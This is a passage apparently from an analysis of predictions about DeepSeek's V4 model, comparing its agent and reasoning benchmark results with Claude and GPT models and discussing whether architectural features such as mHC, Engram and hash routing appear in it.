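The coding prediction is difficult to score because the competition changed before V4 came out. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent tasks, in which a model works through a job in many steps, V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. On standard reasoning benchmarks, it beat GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. These results don't test the earlier claim exactly, since The Information's sources were describing internal coding benchmarks from before its January article.

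Those who expected mHC were right, but they based their prediction on DeepSeek's research paper rather than the kernels. The same reasoning would have wrongly predicted Engram, which DeepSeek published within a few weeks of mHC. The architecture described in *DeepSeek-V4* has no Engram module, and DeepSeek writes that any unspecified details follow V3, which came out more than a year before Engram.

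The closest thing to Engram in V4 is hash routing, which the first three expert layers use. It chooses experts by applying a fixed rule to a token's ID. Like Engram, it depends directly on the token, but it only chooses experts and doesn't look up stored content.

The later model V4.1-Flash does contain Engram, according to MindStudio.
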